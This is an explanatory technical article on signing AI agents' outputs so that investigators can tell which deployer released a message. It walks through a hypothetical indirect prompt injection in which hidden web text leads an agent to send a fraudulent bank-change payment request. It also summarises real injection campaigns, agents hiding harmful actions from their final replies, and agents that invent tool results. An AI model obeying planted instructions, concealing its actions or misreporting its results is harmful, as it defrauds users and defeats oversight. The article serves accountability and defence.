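# Signed Output Hashes for AI Agents: Establishing Which Deployer Released an Output, and What the Signature Cannot Show

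## The question of who released an output, and the terms needed to answer it

A signed output hash is a short fingerprint of something an AI agent sent out, signed with a cryptographic key belonging to the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and tools to carry out tasks such as searching the web, filling in forms, sending messages and handing work to other agents. When a message causes harm, investigators need to know whose agent sent it, which is hard to establish when several organisations' agents have worked on the same task. The signed hash lets investigators match a reported message to the deployer whose software released it.

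In a hypothetical case, company A runs a purchasing service, and its agent delegates an order to an agent that company B runs. While looking for a supplier, B's agent opens a web page containing text, hidden from human visitors, that instructs any AI agent to tell the buyer that the supplier has changed banks. B's agent then releases a message asking A's customer to pay into a new account. The customer pays, discovers that the account belongs to a stranger, and reports the message. Both companies deny sending it.

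Both denials could be honest. Nobody at B wrote the message, and B's staff may have seen only a summary of the completed order. But B could also be lying, A's agent could have sent the message itself, an outsider could have imitated either company, or the customer could have altered or invented the text. The message on the customer's screen is consistent with all of these explanations.

The dispute mixes up four questions:

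- Which deployer released these bytes? (Bytes are the units in which computers store and send text. The released bytes are the exact sequence that left the deployer's system, before any later display, copying or reformatting.)
- Who authorised the task? A asked B's agent to buy something. Whether that request covered writing to the customer about payment depends on the permissions A gave.
- Why did the agent produce the message? The web page is one explanation. A blunder by the model or an order from a dishonest employee at B would be others.
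- Who is responsible? The person who planted the text, B for running an agent that obeyed it, and A for passing the work to B are all candidates, and law and contract decide between them.

A signed output hash helps establish who released an output. Investigators need other evidence for authorisation, cause and responsibility, although knowing whose logs to request helps a good deal. Keeping these questions separate prevents some bad inferences. B's system may have released the message without anyone at B wanting it to, and A may have authorised the purchase without authorising any mention of bank accounts.

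### Model, agent, runtime and deployer

The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot send anything by itself. B may not own the model its agent uses, since many companies rent one from a developer and run it on the developer's machines. The model returns text to B, such as a request to use the "send message" tool with a given recipient and body.

Ordinary software around the model, called the deployer runtime, then acts on the request and carries the agent's outputs to the outside world. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, calls much the same layer the "harness" and points out that agent actions pass through it, which makes it a natural place for monitoring and logging. The word "agent" has no settled definition, as the brief acknowledges, but in practice it covers the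 whole assembly of model, runtime and tools working towards a goal for some user.

The deployer is the organisation or service that hosts the agent, controls its signing key and releases its outputs. In the invented case, A and B are both deployers, the firm that trained B's model is a developer, and the customer is neither. One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as when a developer offers an agent under its own name, but an investigator should not assume this. Knowing which model generated a message would not identify B as the deployer, since hundreds of companies may rent the same model.

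A message counts as released when the runtime passes it to the outside world. A draft that the model abandoned or a runtime filter blocked is not released. This is why Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, have the deployer's runtime hash and sign outputs and keep the key away from the agent. If the agent held the key, an attacker who can make it follow instructions could make it sign text that never left the system, or hand over the key.

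### How a web page can steer an agent

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, people had mostly worried about users typing hostile prompts into a chatbot themselves, but the paper showed that an attacker with no access to the conversation could leave a prompt where the system was likely to fetch it. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar could read whichever page the user had open, and found that the attacks worked even when the text was invisible to the user. They already listed fraud as a threat, because a manipulated assistant could recommend a scam site and people might trust its recommendation more than a phishing email.

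The attack works because B's standing instructions, A's order and the contents of the web page all reach the model in the same input. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes this input as a single stream of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Hardware enforces a boundary between an operating system's core and the programs it runs, but a language model has no equivalent boundary between instructions to follow and data to consider. Developers train models to give retrieved text less authority, which helps, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

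*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes a campaign the company found on the live web that closely resembles the invented case. A fake documentation page for a software library used text placed far off-screen, and metadata meant for search engines, to tell agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and to direct them to a payment. Zscaler's researchers built a test agent with a payment tool, no spending limit and no real money, and ran it with 26 models, four of which paid. It is unclear whether any agent outside the test paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for.

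Planted instructions are still rare on the web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed about 15,400 instances on 11,700 pages. Many had purposes other than fraud, such as detecting bots or keeping a site's content out of AI systems. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. In tests on 13 models, smaller models given the page as plain text followed the instructions most often, at a rate of up to 8%. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

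Skilled attackers who can keep trying do better than those figures suggest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action without hinting at it in its closing reply. Some attacks worked on every model, with success rates per attempt from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at the lowest rate, someone who tries two hundred variants should expect about one success. The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not as a forecast of real incidents. The concealment matters just as much in the invented case, because B's staff could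 read their agent's closing reply and sincerely deny that it had done anything harmful.

Those models are now about a year old, and at least some newer ones resist these attacks better. Anthropic describes its Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for them. But the problem remains. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, the competition ran again several times up to August 2026, and Reflection and other leading labs are now paying for a three-week public bounty on injections against agents in production.

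### Why a login or an access token does not settle the question

B's agent had to log in to do its work, but the login may not show who sent the message. Systems control agents with credentials such as passwords, keys and access tokens. A password or key establishes an identity. After that check, the system issues an access token, a piece of data that the agent presents with its requests. Two common standards are JSON Web Token, a format for signed statements about a holder, and OAuth, a procedure for granting limited permissions. Liu and Yu object to using either as evidence of release because a credential records who may act at the time it is issued and need not have any connection to what the agent sends afterwards.

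Suppose that A's server issues B's agent a token at 9:00, the agent reads the poisoned page at 9:20, and the fraudulent message goes out at 9:25. The signature on the token covers statements written at 9:00, which say that this is B's purchasing agent, that it may act on this order, and that the permission ends at noon. If the message had been a harmless delivery notice instead, the token would be identical. An investigator can therefore use the token as evidence that A gave B's agent permission to act, but not as evidence of which message left B's system, or whether any did.

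The recipient in this case is a customer with no server that could log the token and the message together. Such logs are worth having, but the recipient keeps them and could have edited them, and B has still signed nothing about the text.

Injection makes credentials even less informative, because a manipulated agent keeps its valid permissions. The O'Reilly commentary describes the ForcedLeak attack, which researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. They put instructions in the description field of a web form that fed Salesforce's agent platform. When an employee later asked the agent to process the form, the agent also sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain had expired and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars, but it was still on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, so every security control treated the traffic as legitimate.

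To connect B with the text itself, B's runtime has to produce a statement about the text at the moment of release. This statement, called the output record, contains the output hash.

| | Access token | Output record |
|---|---|---|
| Time of issue | Before the agent acts | As the output leaves the runtime |
| Contents under the signature | Identity, permission, expiry time | Output hash, deployer's name, times |
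| Effect of changing the message | None | The hash no longer matches |
| Question it bears on | Who authorised the task | Which deployer released these bytes |

### What a hash does

A hash function computes a short value of fixed length from a sequence of bytes of almost any length. SHA-256, one of the functions in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal digits. Programmers check their software against published examples. For the three letters "abc", the reference page *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3* lists this value:

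ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad

Anyone who runs SHA-256 on those three bytes gets the same result. An empty message gives a value that begins e3b0c442, and a test string of about a gigabyte gives one that begins 50e72a0e. Both values are also 256 bits long.

Two properties make the hash value useful as a fingerprint. Preimage resistance means nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given hash. Collision resistance means nobody can feasibly find two different messages with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible messages than the $2^{256}$ possible values, but a blind search for one takes around $2^{128}$ attempts, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. If collisions were easy to find, B could prepare a harmless delivery notice and a fraudulent payment request with the same hash, release the fraudulent request, and later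 claim to have sent the notice.

A hash does not keep predictable text secret, even if the hash function is preimage resistant. Someone who suspects that a message follows a standard template with one of a thousand account numbers can hash all thousand versions and see which hash matches.

A hash also does not show who computed it. The customer could invent a message, hash it, and claim that the hash came from B.

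### What a signature adds

A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on a particular message. Anyone can use the public key to check that signature, but not to create one.

The arithmetic behind one widely used family of signatures, which includes the Ed25519 scheme in Liu and Yu's prototype, shows why. The private key is a very large random number $x$. The public key is $P = xG$, where $G$ is a fixed, public point on an elliptic curve and $xG$ means $G$ added to itself $x$ times. Getting from $x$ to $P$ is quick, and nobody knows a feasible way back on an ordinary computer. To sign a message $m$, the signer takes a fresh secret number $r$ and computes

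$$R = rG, \qquad k = \mathrm{hash}(R, P, m), \qquad s = r + kx.$$

The signature is the pair $(R, s)$. A verifier recomputes $k$ and tests whether $sG = R + kP$. The two sides agree for a genuine signature because $sG = rG + kxG$. A forger without $x$ could choose $s$ and $k$ first and then solve for $R$, but $k$ has to equal a hash that includes $R$, and every change to $R$ changes the hash. The hash also includes the message, so nobody can copy a signature from one message to another.

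Only someone with the private key can sign, but that person could be a thief. The verifier also needs a reliable way to know that the public key $P$ belongs to B. A key registry, which lists deployers and their public keys, serves this purpose.

NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (1995) has the sender hash a message to make the signature and the receiver hash it again to verify the signature. In the invented case, B's runtime hashes the payment message as it leaves, puts the hash in an output record with B's name and the time, and signs the record. The investigator later hashes the message that the customer reported, compares the result with the hash in the record, and checks the signature with B's public key. If both checks succeed, B can't deny sending the message without arguing that someone else had its key or that its runtime signed bytes it had not released.

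## Building and signing the record of an output

In Liu and Yu's prototype, the runtime makes the output record after the agent has produced an output and before anything leaves for a recipient or another agent. For company B's payment message, the steps would be:

1. B's agent asks to use the "send message" tool, and the runtime prepares the message exactly as it will go out.
2. The runtime computes the SHA-256 hash of those bytes.
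3. It fills in the other fields of the record, such as B's name and the time.
4. It writes the record in canonical form, one agreed way of turning the same data into bytes, so that a verifier can later reproduce those bytes.
5. It signs the bytes with B's Ed25519 private key and attaches the signature and an identifier for the key.

Then it releases the message. The agent has no part in steps 2 to 5 and doesn't fill in any signed field.

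Anything that can change or stop the message has to run before step 2. If B's mail system adds a legal footer after the runtime has signed, the customer receives bytes that no longer match the hash. If a safety filter runs after signing, it can block a message for which B already has a signed record. Even with the right order, signing comes slightly before delivery, so a crash between the two leaves a record of a message nobody received. Signing after delivery seems worse for an investigation, because a crash between the two would leave a delivered message with no record.

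### What the record contains

A record for B's message might look like this. The names `output_hash`, `binding_scope`, `ancestry_depth`, `chain_proof` and `key_id` come from Liu and Yu, and the other names and all the values are illustrative.

```
{
  "version": "1",
  "system_id": "b-purchasing",
  "instance_id": "agent-0417",
  "deployer": "Company B",
  "created": "2026-11-03T09:25:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-11-04T09:25:00Z",
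  "output_hash": "[SHA-256 of the message: 64 hex digits]",
  "nonce": "[128 random bits: 32 hex digits]",
  "binding_scope": "per_tool_call",
  "parent": "[reference to A's record]",
  "ancestry_depth": 2,
  "chain_proof": "[evidence linking this record to A's]",
  "lifecycle": "new"
}

key_id:    [identifier derived from B's public key]
signature: [Ed25519 signature over the whole record: 64 bytes]
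```

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Version | Tells the verifier which format to expect |
| System and instance identifiers | Distinguish B's purchasing system from its other systems, and this running agent from its siblings |
| Deployer name | Tells the verifier whose key to look up |
| Creation and expiry times | State when B made the record and how long a verifier should accept it |
| Output hash | Ties the record to the released bytes |
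| Nonce | A random value used once, which lets a verifier notice that someone is presenting the record again |
| Binding scope | States how much output the hash covers |
| Parent, ancestry depth, chain proof | Place the record in the chain of delegation from A to B |
| Lifecycle | Notes whether the agent instance is new, reloaded, branched from another, composite or fine-tuned |
| Policy and attributes (optional, not shown) | Leave room for whatever else the deployer wants to sign |
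| Key identifier (outside the record) | Tells the verifier which of B's keys to use |

The record does not contain the message, so B can give its records to an investigator without disclosing its customers' correspondence. But somebody has to keep the message, or there will be nothing to compare with the hash.

The standard fields also don't name the recipient. If the runtime hashes only the text of the message, B could admit releasing that text but claim it went to somebody else. B could instead hash the whole tool call, including the recipient, but then the customer, who has only the text, could not reproduce the hash without B's help. It seems better to hash the text alone and put the recipient's address in one of the optional attribute fields, which the signature also covers.

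### Who signs, and with what kind of key

If an agent signed its own outputs, the model would choose what to submit to the signing tool. The hidden text on the web page could then cause B's agent to send the payment request but submit a harmless delivery notice for signing, or skip signing altogether. If the runtime signs whatever it is about to send, the model can't substitute another message or skip signing, although an attacker who takes over the runtime or steals its key can still sign anything.

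Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, gives the signature to the agent that does the work. AIP stands for Agent Identity Protocol, and its longer form uses a token to which successive parties add signed blocks. The first block states what the person or system that started the task permits. Each agent that delegates adds a block that can only narrow those permissions, and the last agent may add a completion block with a hash of the result, the cost and a verification status. Completion blocks are optional, and Prakash describes three levels of trust in them:

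- By default the block is self-reported, so it shows who made the claim about the result but not that the claim is true.
- The delegator can check the result and add its own signed attestation.
- An outside party, such as a human reviewer or an audit service, can sign an attestation.

The first version of the protocol does not enforce the second or third level. Prakash acknowledges that a dishonest agent can misreport its result hash and that cryptography alone will not detect it. For example, the result hash in the sample completion block in *AIP* begins e3b0c4, as does the SHA-256 hash of an empty message. This is surely a placeholder, but a real block with that hash would pass every signature check while recording an empty result.

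A countersignature from A would help only if A had seen the payment message. B's agent sent the message directly to the customer and gave A a summary of the order, so A could check and honestly countersign only a hash of the summary.

An implementer could keep an AIP agent's key in the runtime, out of the model's reach, and have the runtime write the completion block. The result would be close to Liu and Yu's record. But a verifier cannot tell from the signature on either record which part of the deployer's software signed it. Someone has to inspect the deployer's system to confirm that the runtime does the signing.

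In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) has the runtime write and authenticate the record, but with a shared secret key instead of a private and public key. Basu's system, NabaOS, is meant to catch agents that report made-up tool results to their users. The runtime carries out each tool call and writes a receipt containing hashes of the input and the raw output, a count of the results and a few extracted facts. It then adds an HMAC, a short code computed from the data and the secret key. A verifier checks the code by recomputing it with the same key. On 1,800 synthetic scenarios, NabaOS caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of misstated counts, and it added less than 15 milliseconds to each response.

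A shared secret is fine for that job, because the same runtime makes and checks the receipts and the model never sees the key. But it can't convince an outsider. An investigator would need the secret to check B's receipts, and anyone who has the secret can also make new ones. Once B shared it, B could disown any receipt by saying that someone else had forged it. Prakash makes the same objection to an older kind of access token based on shared secrets, which turns every verifier into "a potential forger". Ed25519 avoids the problem because a verifier needs only B's public key.

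Basu's receipts also show why the signature should cover the whole record. The paper states that changing the result count would invalidate the code, but the formula it lists covers only the identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the time. Someone could therefore change a count of three to five and the code would still match. The output hash would expose the change only to someone who still had the raw output. Liu and Yu's runtime signs the complete record, so changing any field invalidates the signature.

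### How much output one record should cover

Liu and Yu's format has four labels for the scope of a record. The paper doesn't define them in detail, but their natural readings would have quite different effects in the invented case.

| Label | What one hash covers | Effect for the customer's message |
|---|---|---|
| `per_session` | Everything the agent sent during a session | The customer has one message and cannot recompute the hash without all the others |
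| `per_turn` | Everything sent in one round of the conversation | The same problem, if the agent also wrote to A in that round |
| `per_tool_call` | One use of a tool, such as "send message" | The message has a record of its own |
| `per_n_tokens` | One stretch of a longer output | Several records each cover a piece of the message |

For agents that act through tools, signing one record per outgoing tool call looks like the sensible default. In this case, signing only the final answer would have covered B's summary to A but not the payment request, which had gone out earlier through a tool. An attacker who wants to hide an action will try to keep it out of the final answer, so signing only final answers would tend to miss the messages investigators most need.

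Streamed messages are harder to sign because many services show text to the reader while the model is still writing it, but the runtime can't finish hashing a message until the last byte exists. If the connection drops halfway, the customer has half a message and B has no record of it. B could hold the text back until it is complete, which makes the reader wait, or sign it in segments as the model writes.

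Separately signed segments can be rearranged. Suppose that B's runtime signs these four pieces:

- "Pay into "
- "account 1111"
- ", not "
- "account 2222"

Somebody who swaps the second and fourth pieces gets "Pay into account 2222, not account 1111", and every piece still has B's genuine signature. Liu and Yu's prototype could not detect the swap. It has the scope labels but no session identifiers, segment numbers or tool-call identifiers, and Liu and Yu say that a deployment needs explicit session and sequence fields before it can make any claim about reordering. The nonces don't help because they are random. Creation times might show the order if the clock is fine enough, but they would not reveal a missing piece.

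A hash chain over numbered segments would fix most of this. Let $s$ be a random identifier for the session, $m_i$ the bytes of segment $i$, and $f_i$ a flag that is 1 for the last segment and 0 for the others. For each segment, the runtime builds the record

$$r_i = \mathrm{canon}\big(s,\; i,\; \mathrm{SHA256}(m_i),\; p_i,\; f_i\big), \qquad p_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(r_{i-1}),$$

where $\mathrm{canon}$ means writing the fields in canonical form and $p_1$ is a fixed starting value. It then signs $r_i$. A verifier who has the whole stream checks the signatures and segment hashes, and also that the numbers run from 1 without a gap, that each $p_i$ matches the record before it, and that the last record has its flag set.

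If someone swaps two segments, the numbers and links are wrong. A segment taken from another customer's session has the wrong $s$. If someone cuts off the end, no record has the closing flag, but a dropped connection has the same effect.

Each $p_i$ depends on all the earlier records, so a signature on $r_{10}$ covers the first ten segments. B could save work by signing only every tenth record, but a crash at segment 17 would then leave segments 11 to 17 unsigned.

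*HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance; Dalugoda, 2026) uses a similar construction for a different purpose, recording how a human's authorisation passes from agent to agent. It numbers the handovers from 1 and treats a gap in the numbering as an error. The signature on each handover covers the full text of all the earlier ones. This works for a handful of handovers, but if a stream of 200 segments were signed this way, the runtime would have to process $200 \times 201 / 2 = 20{,}100$ records in total. The chain above handles only one new record and one previous record at each step.

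### Canonical form

Output records are typically written in JSON, a common text format for structured data that allows the same data to be written in many ways. Programs treat `{"a":1,"b":2}` and `{ "b": 2, "a": 1 }` as equivalent, but the two texts have different bytes and therefore different hashes, so a signature on one fails verification on the other. If a database reorders the fields in B's record, a genuine signature will fail verification unless the signer and the verifier agree on one way of writing the record out.

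Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, provide a widely cited set of rules, also known as RFC 8785. It is an informational document, not an official internet standard, but both AIP and HDP use it. The main rules are:

- Leave out all spaces and line breaks between elements.
- Sort the fields of every object by name, including objects inside other objects, but keep lists in their original order.
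- Write numbers as JavaScript does, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30.
- Write accented letters and other non-English characters as they are, and encode the result in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes.
- Reject an object in which the same field name appears twice.

The last rule matters for security because if a record contained two "deployer" fields, one naming A and the other B, two programs could read the same signed bytes and identify different signers.

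Liu and Yu's prototype sorts the fields and removes the spaces, but it replaces every non-English character with an escape code. If the deployer's name contained the letter "ü", JCS would write it as two bytes and the prototype would write the six characters `\u00fc`. A verifier with a standard JCS library would then hash different bytes and reject a valid signature. Liu and Yu say that their method is consistent within the prototype but does not implement JCS. The difference has no effect in their tests because the signer and the verifier share the same code, but it would matter if B, A and an outside investigator each used their own software.

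Numbers can cause trouble even when everyone follows JCS, which treats them all as double-precision values. These represent every whole number exactly only up to about 9 quadrillion ($9 \times 10^{15}$). A 128-bit nonce can be far larger than that, and the current time in nanoseconds since 1970 already is. If B writes either as a number, rounding will alter it. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such values as text, as the example record does with its nonce.

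The runtime should convert only the record to canonical form. It should hash the message exactly as sent, because any dispute would be about those bytes.

A deployer can also avoid the problem by encoding the record once, signing the encoded bytes and sending exactly those bytes with the signature. The verifier then doesn't have to reproduce them. JSON Web Signature, an established standard for signed data, works this way. But people can't read the record in a log without decoding it, which is why Rundgren and colleagues preferred to keep the data in JSON format.

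### Signed web requests

Some agents already sign the requests they send to websites. These signatures often don't cover the message itself, though an investigator who finds one might assume it does.

The RFC Editor's *HTTP Message Signatures* specifies a general method for signing selected parts of a web request or response. The signer chooses the parts, such as the host name, the path or particular header fields, and lists them next to the signature. The body, which holds content such as the text of a message or a form, cannot be signed directly. Instead, the sender puts a hash of the body in the Content-Digest header, defined in the RFC Editor's *Digest Fields*, and signs that header. The receiver must then check the signature, hash the body that arrived and compare the two hashes. A receiver that skips the comparison would accept a substituted body, because the signature does not cover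 the body itself.

Web Bot Auth applies this method to bots and AI agents. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version, a draft of September 2026 from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Under the draft, a signature must cover the following:

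- the host name or the full address of the request
- the web address where the sender publishes its keys
- the times of creation and expiry, a key identifier and a tag naming the protocol

The draft recommends signing the method and the path as well. It says "No component covers the body" and leaves Content-Digest, a hash of the body, optional. Meunier and Major reason that most automated traffic only fetches pages and has no body, and that a compulsory hash would force agents to hold back data they could otherwise stream. That is reasonable for web crawlers, but agents do most of their damage with requests that have bodies, such as messages, orders and payments, so an optional hash can leave unsigned the content an investigation most needs.

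If B's runtime sends the payment message through a messaging company's web service and signs only the compulsory parts of the request, the signature would be valid for any path and any body sent to that host until it expires. The recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. Encryption on the connection keeps outsiders from copying the signature, but the messaging company has it and could attach it to any text. The company's logs would be good evidence that B's key signed a request to it that day, but not of what the request contained.

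If B had included the hash of the body, the signed request would serve many of the purposes of an output record, and it would also identify the destination host. But the signature belongs to the request that reached the messaging company, and the customer may receive only the text. An intermediate server that compresses the body would also change the hash and break the signature.

The specifications allow a signer to cover the body but do not require it, and a log entry that records only "signature valid" does not show whether the signer did. None of the example requests in the Web Bot Auth draft has a signature that covers a body. Every signed request has a Signature-Input header that lists the parts its signature covers, so investigators can check that list for `content-digest`. Website operators who want to use their logs as evidence should keep that header, the signature and the body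 together.

In Web Bot Auth, Meunier and Major take the same position on keys as Liu and Yu, and forbid shared-secret codes because such codes make auditing difficult and let a signer deny having signed.

### How many agents sign, and what it costs

The 2025 AI Agent Index, as cited by Dalugoda, found that only one of the 30 deployed agents it surveyed, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. The number has probably grown since. The Web Bot Auth draft mentions deployments that still send an older version of one of its headers, so some organisations were using the method before the current draft, and software for it is available in several programming languages. But the number of agents that sign requests is weak evidence of how many sign their outputs, since a request signature may leave out the body.

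The receiving side was even less prepared. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. None of the servers required authentication.

Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle to signing. Liu and Yu added their signing step to LangGraph, a framework for building agents as a series of connected steps, or nodes. They tested it with three nodes: a planner, a researcher, and a writer that ran under a second deployer. Across 1,000 runs on a laptop, signing took an average of 0.171 milliseconds per node, or about half a millisecond per task. At that speed, a runtime that signed 100 segments of streamed text a second would spend about 17 milliseconds of each second on signing.

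The nodes in this test returned fixed text and called no language model, so the figure measures only the signing step. One model call in Prakash's experiments took about a second, roughly 6,000 times as long. The figure also excludes the delay of requesting each signature from a separate key service. A deployer that keeps its private key on another machine, out of reach of a compromised runtime, would add that delay to every output.

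## Protecting the signing key and fixing the time of a record

A signature on an output record counts as evidence against B only if B's runtime alone could have made it. Liu and Yu set out which parts of the system an investigator has to trust and what follows if one of them fails. The investigator has to trust four parts, but not the agent or the network.

| Assumption | What the investigator loses if it is false |
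|---|---|
| The runtime signs exactly what it releases | Records stop matching what B sent. B may have sent messages without records, or signed messages it never sent |
| The private key is secret | A valid record may be a thief's forgery, and the thief may also name a false parent for it |
| The registry admits only deployers whose identity someone has checked | An impostor's records look as good as a real deployer's |
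| The verifier carries out every check | An altered message or a revoked key may pass |

A faulty verifier does the least lasting harm, because an investigator can repeat the check with other software. Nobody can retroactively fix a compromised runtime or a stolen key, so deployers have to protect both in advance.

### Keeping the key from being copied

If B's private key is a file on its server, an intruder can copy it and sign records from anywhere until the registry revokes the key, and B may never notice.

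A hardware security module is a dedicated device that generates a private key, stores it, and signs data on request without releasing the key. An intruder on B's server can't copy the key but can request signatures until B shuts the intruder out.

Unless a separate control approves the contents first, the module signs whatever it is sent, including a record with the wrong date or a record of a message that never went out. An intruder with an hour's access could have it sign thousands of records dated next month and use them later. B should therefore revoke the key after a break-in even if the key never left the module. Comparing the module's count of signatures with the number of outputs released would also help, provided the intruder couldn't edit both numbers.

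B could also split the key. In a threshold signature scheme, several devices each hold a share, and a minimum number of them, say two out of three, must take part in every signature. A thief with one share can't sign. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, warns that the shares may still all be in one compromised environment. For example, storing them on three servers with the same administrator password would add little protection, because a thief with that password could get all three.

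### Showing outsiders which code held the key

Even with these protections, someone still has to inspect B's system to confirm that the runtime does the signing. A trusted execution environment can partly replace that inspection. It is a protected area of a computer that keeps a program's memory encrypted, so that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or alter it. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are versions for servers. They support remote attestation, which gives outsiders evidence of what is running inside:

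1. As B's runtime starts, the processor's trusted components hash the code. This hash is the launch measurement.
2. The runtime generates its signing key pair inside the protected area.
3. It requests a report that contains the launch measurement and a hash of the new public key.
4. The trusted components sign the report with a key that the chip maker has certified.
5. An outsider checks that signature and compares the launch measurement with one computed from the runtime's published code.

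If the measurements match, the outsider has good evidence that this code held the private key. Someone still has to read the code to check that it signs exactly what it releases and never exports the key. B should archive the report, since it can't produce one for a machine it has switched off.

The attestation report identifies the code but not the organisation running it. Anyone can run B's published runtime on their own hardware and get a genuine report, so the registry needs separate proof that the key is B's. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related problem with secure connections that use attestation to check the server's software. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to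 a compromised machine.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the protection that attestation depends on. In WireTap and Battering RAM, the attacker inserts a small circuit board between the processor and the memory. Intel (2025) acknowledged that attackers could use either method against SGX's attestation keys, which sign the reports.

A third attack, TEE.fail, worked on the newer DDR5 memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost under $1,000, and in some cases the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines with trusted status. With an extracted attestation key, B could keep its signing key in an ordinary file and still show an investigator a valid report that the signing key was protected.

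In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a board with $159 worth of parts to make selected writes to memory disappear. The attacker needs control of the server's main software and one brief visit to install the board. On TDX, the researchers replaced the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one, and their machine then passed remote attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that no earlier attack of this type had tampered with an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only reading data from it.

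Some attacks don't require physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents an attack on SEV-SNP in which a malicious hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, can forge valid attestation reports. Anyone relying on these reports must also trust the chip maker. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nothing in the design would stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly issuing valid reports for a fake environment.

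Intel and AMD both consider interposer attacks, which use an inserted board, outside what their products promise to prevent. Intel did not plan to give WireTap and Battering RAM a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and it kept its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different physical attack that AMD also considered out of scope. Interposer attacks are harder to fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the chips' memory encryption, which always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same value, and concludes that a fix requires new hardware.

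How much this matters depends on who can reach the machine. If B rents a server in a large cloud company's guarded data centre, B would probably need an accomplice there to install a board. If B owns the server, B has the machine in its own building and also has the most reason to forge a report. Intel advises people who rely on attestation to find out how the machines are physically protected, and says owners can use their platform certificates to show which machines they control. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for the machine. An investigator who receives an attestation report from B should also ask where the server stood and who had access to it.

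### Registering, replacing and revoking keys

In Liu and Yu's design, the key registry is each verifier's local list of the deployer keys it accepts, much like a web browser's list of trusted certificate authorities. Whoever admits keys to the list should check B's legal identity and ask B to sign a fresh random challenge, which shows that B has the private key. The identity check prevents an impostor from enrolling as B, and the challenge prevents B from enrolling A's public key as its own, which could confuse later attribution. Liu and Yu state that their protocol does not protect an open system in which attackers can register themselves.

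B should replace its key from time to time, to limit how many records depend on any one key. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes suitable rules as part of Sello, a protocol in which the services that agents call sign receipts of what they received. In Sello, each new key gets its own identifier, and the old public key stays in the registry so that people can check older records.

If the registry deleted B's old public key, an investigator without another copy could no longer check the record of B's payment message. The archive therefore has to include the key and show when it was in use and why the registry believed it was B's. Someone other than B should maintain this archive. In Web Bot Auth, for instance, senders publish their keys at their own web addresses, so a sender could make its old signatures impossible to check by deleting a file that nobody else had saved. B should,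 however, destroy the old private key, because B no longer needs it and a thief could still use it.

Revocation withdraws trust from a key, usually after a theft. Sello's registry lists each revoked key with a revocation time, and people checking receipts may rely on a copy for up to 24 hours. Someone with yesterday's copy could therefore accept a key that its owner revoked this morning. This is a risk for a customer deciding whether to pay, but an investigator can download the current registry. Liu and Yu's prototype lets a verifier revoke a key locally, but it has no lasting way to tell other verifiers about the revocation and no production procedure for rotating keys.

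### Why the signer's own date is not enough

The record of B's payment message gives its creation time as 9:25 on 3 November. B's runtime wrote that time, and anyone with B's private key could write a different one. A thief who copies the key on 10 November can sign a record dated 3 November that looks exactly like a genuine one.

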